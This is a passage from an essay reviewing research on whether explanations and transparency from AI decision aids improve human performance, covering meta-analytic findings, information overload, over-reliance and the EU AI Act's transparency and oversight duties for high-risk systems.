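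Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, separates the value of an AI's advice from the value of explaining it. He combined 33 experiments in which people classified things. People given both advice and explanations did better than people working alone, by 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this help would outperform about 70% of those without it.

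People who received advice with explanations outperformed those who received the same kind of advice without them by only 0.09 standard deviations, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. This means the average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of those without, where 50% would mean no benefit. The advantage was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, which Haag could not distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. When he left out the high-risk experiments, the overall advantage was no longer statistically significant.

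The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. Haag compared explanations that list the most influential inputs, ones that give similar examples, and ones that describe what would have changed the answer. He suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the decision the person has to make. This might account for the mixed results, but his comparison doesn't test that idea.

These findings are compatible with good results from transparency in control rooms. A display that shows an operator which valve has just closed gives her information about the plant that she can act on, while an explanation of why an AI classified a photograph as a dog may add little to what a user can already see in the photograph.

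### How more information can make people worse

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, including how much each bathroom added to the price. When the model was simple, people who saw the formula were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely when those were good, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

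For example, the model overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it counted every bathroom as a benefit. People who could see the formula had enough information to spot the problem, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who saw only the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

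Overload is a risk with robots too. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a robot can activate parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, far more than anyone can follow. But more information doesn't always mean more work. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people with a more transparent display took a quarter less time to reach correct decisions than people with a less transparent one. They also rated their workload slightly lower, at 53.0 compared with 57.6. This may be because they didn't have to work out for themselves what the advice was based on.

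An explanation can also mislead people by sounding sensible when it doesn't reflect how the machine reached its answer, a problem that also affects the written reasoning of language models. Even an accurate explanation can draw attention to the wrong things. Haag cites an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to different information in an investment task and sometimes made their decisions worse.

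Persuasive explanations can raise people's average score while making them worse at catching errors. Suppose an aid gives advice in 100 left-or-right decisions and is wrong in ten of them. Without explanations, a user accepts 80 of the 90 correct recommendations and rejects five of the ten wrong ones, so she makes 85 good decisions. With persuasive explanations, she accepts all 90 correct recommendations but rejects only one of the wrong ones, so she makes 91 good decisions. If some of the aid's errors could kill people, adding the explanations may be more dangerous despite the better score. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency made people depend more on automation, so researchers need to report separately how people respond to good and bad advice.

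The designs that worked best gave people information they could use in the decision at hand. Theodorou and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who received extra feedback about an aid's failures learnt when to rely on it. Theodorou and colleagues also recommend showing ordinary users less detail than developers, for example a progress bar for a robot's task instead of every action it takes. A robot could alert users only when something unusual happens, but it would have to be able to detect its own misbehaviour.

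Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting users choose how much information to see about a system, a possible way to avoid overload, made them no more accurate than a fixed setting. Skraaning and colleagues know of no substitute for testing a design with people in realistic conditions. Such a test should include cases where the system is wrong, to show whether users notice.

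### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be transparent to their users. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own names, must make the systems' operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations or professionals that use the system, such as a bank that buys software to score loan applications.

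The bank must receive instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, when it may fail and how people can oversee it. A loan applicant benefits only indirectly, if the instructions help the bank use the system better. A separate article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

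Because information alone may not be enough, Article 14 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override them and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much.

Interpreting an output is much easier than understanding the mechanism that produced it. Suppose the bank's system gives an applicant a score of 0.2. A loan officer interpreting it needs to know whether it means a 20% chance of default, how accurate such estimates have been, and whether they are less reliable for people with short credit histories. The provider can learn all this by comparing past scores with what borrowers did, even if the system is a neural network that nobody understands. Article 13 therefore requires providers to know a good deal about how their system performs, but not how it arrives at a score. The Act separately requires technical documents that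 describe a system's general logic and main design choices, but a provider could probably describe a network's layout and training without explaining what the trained weights do.
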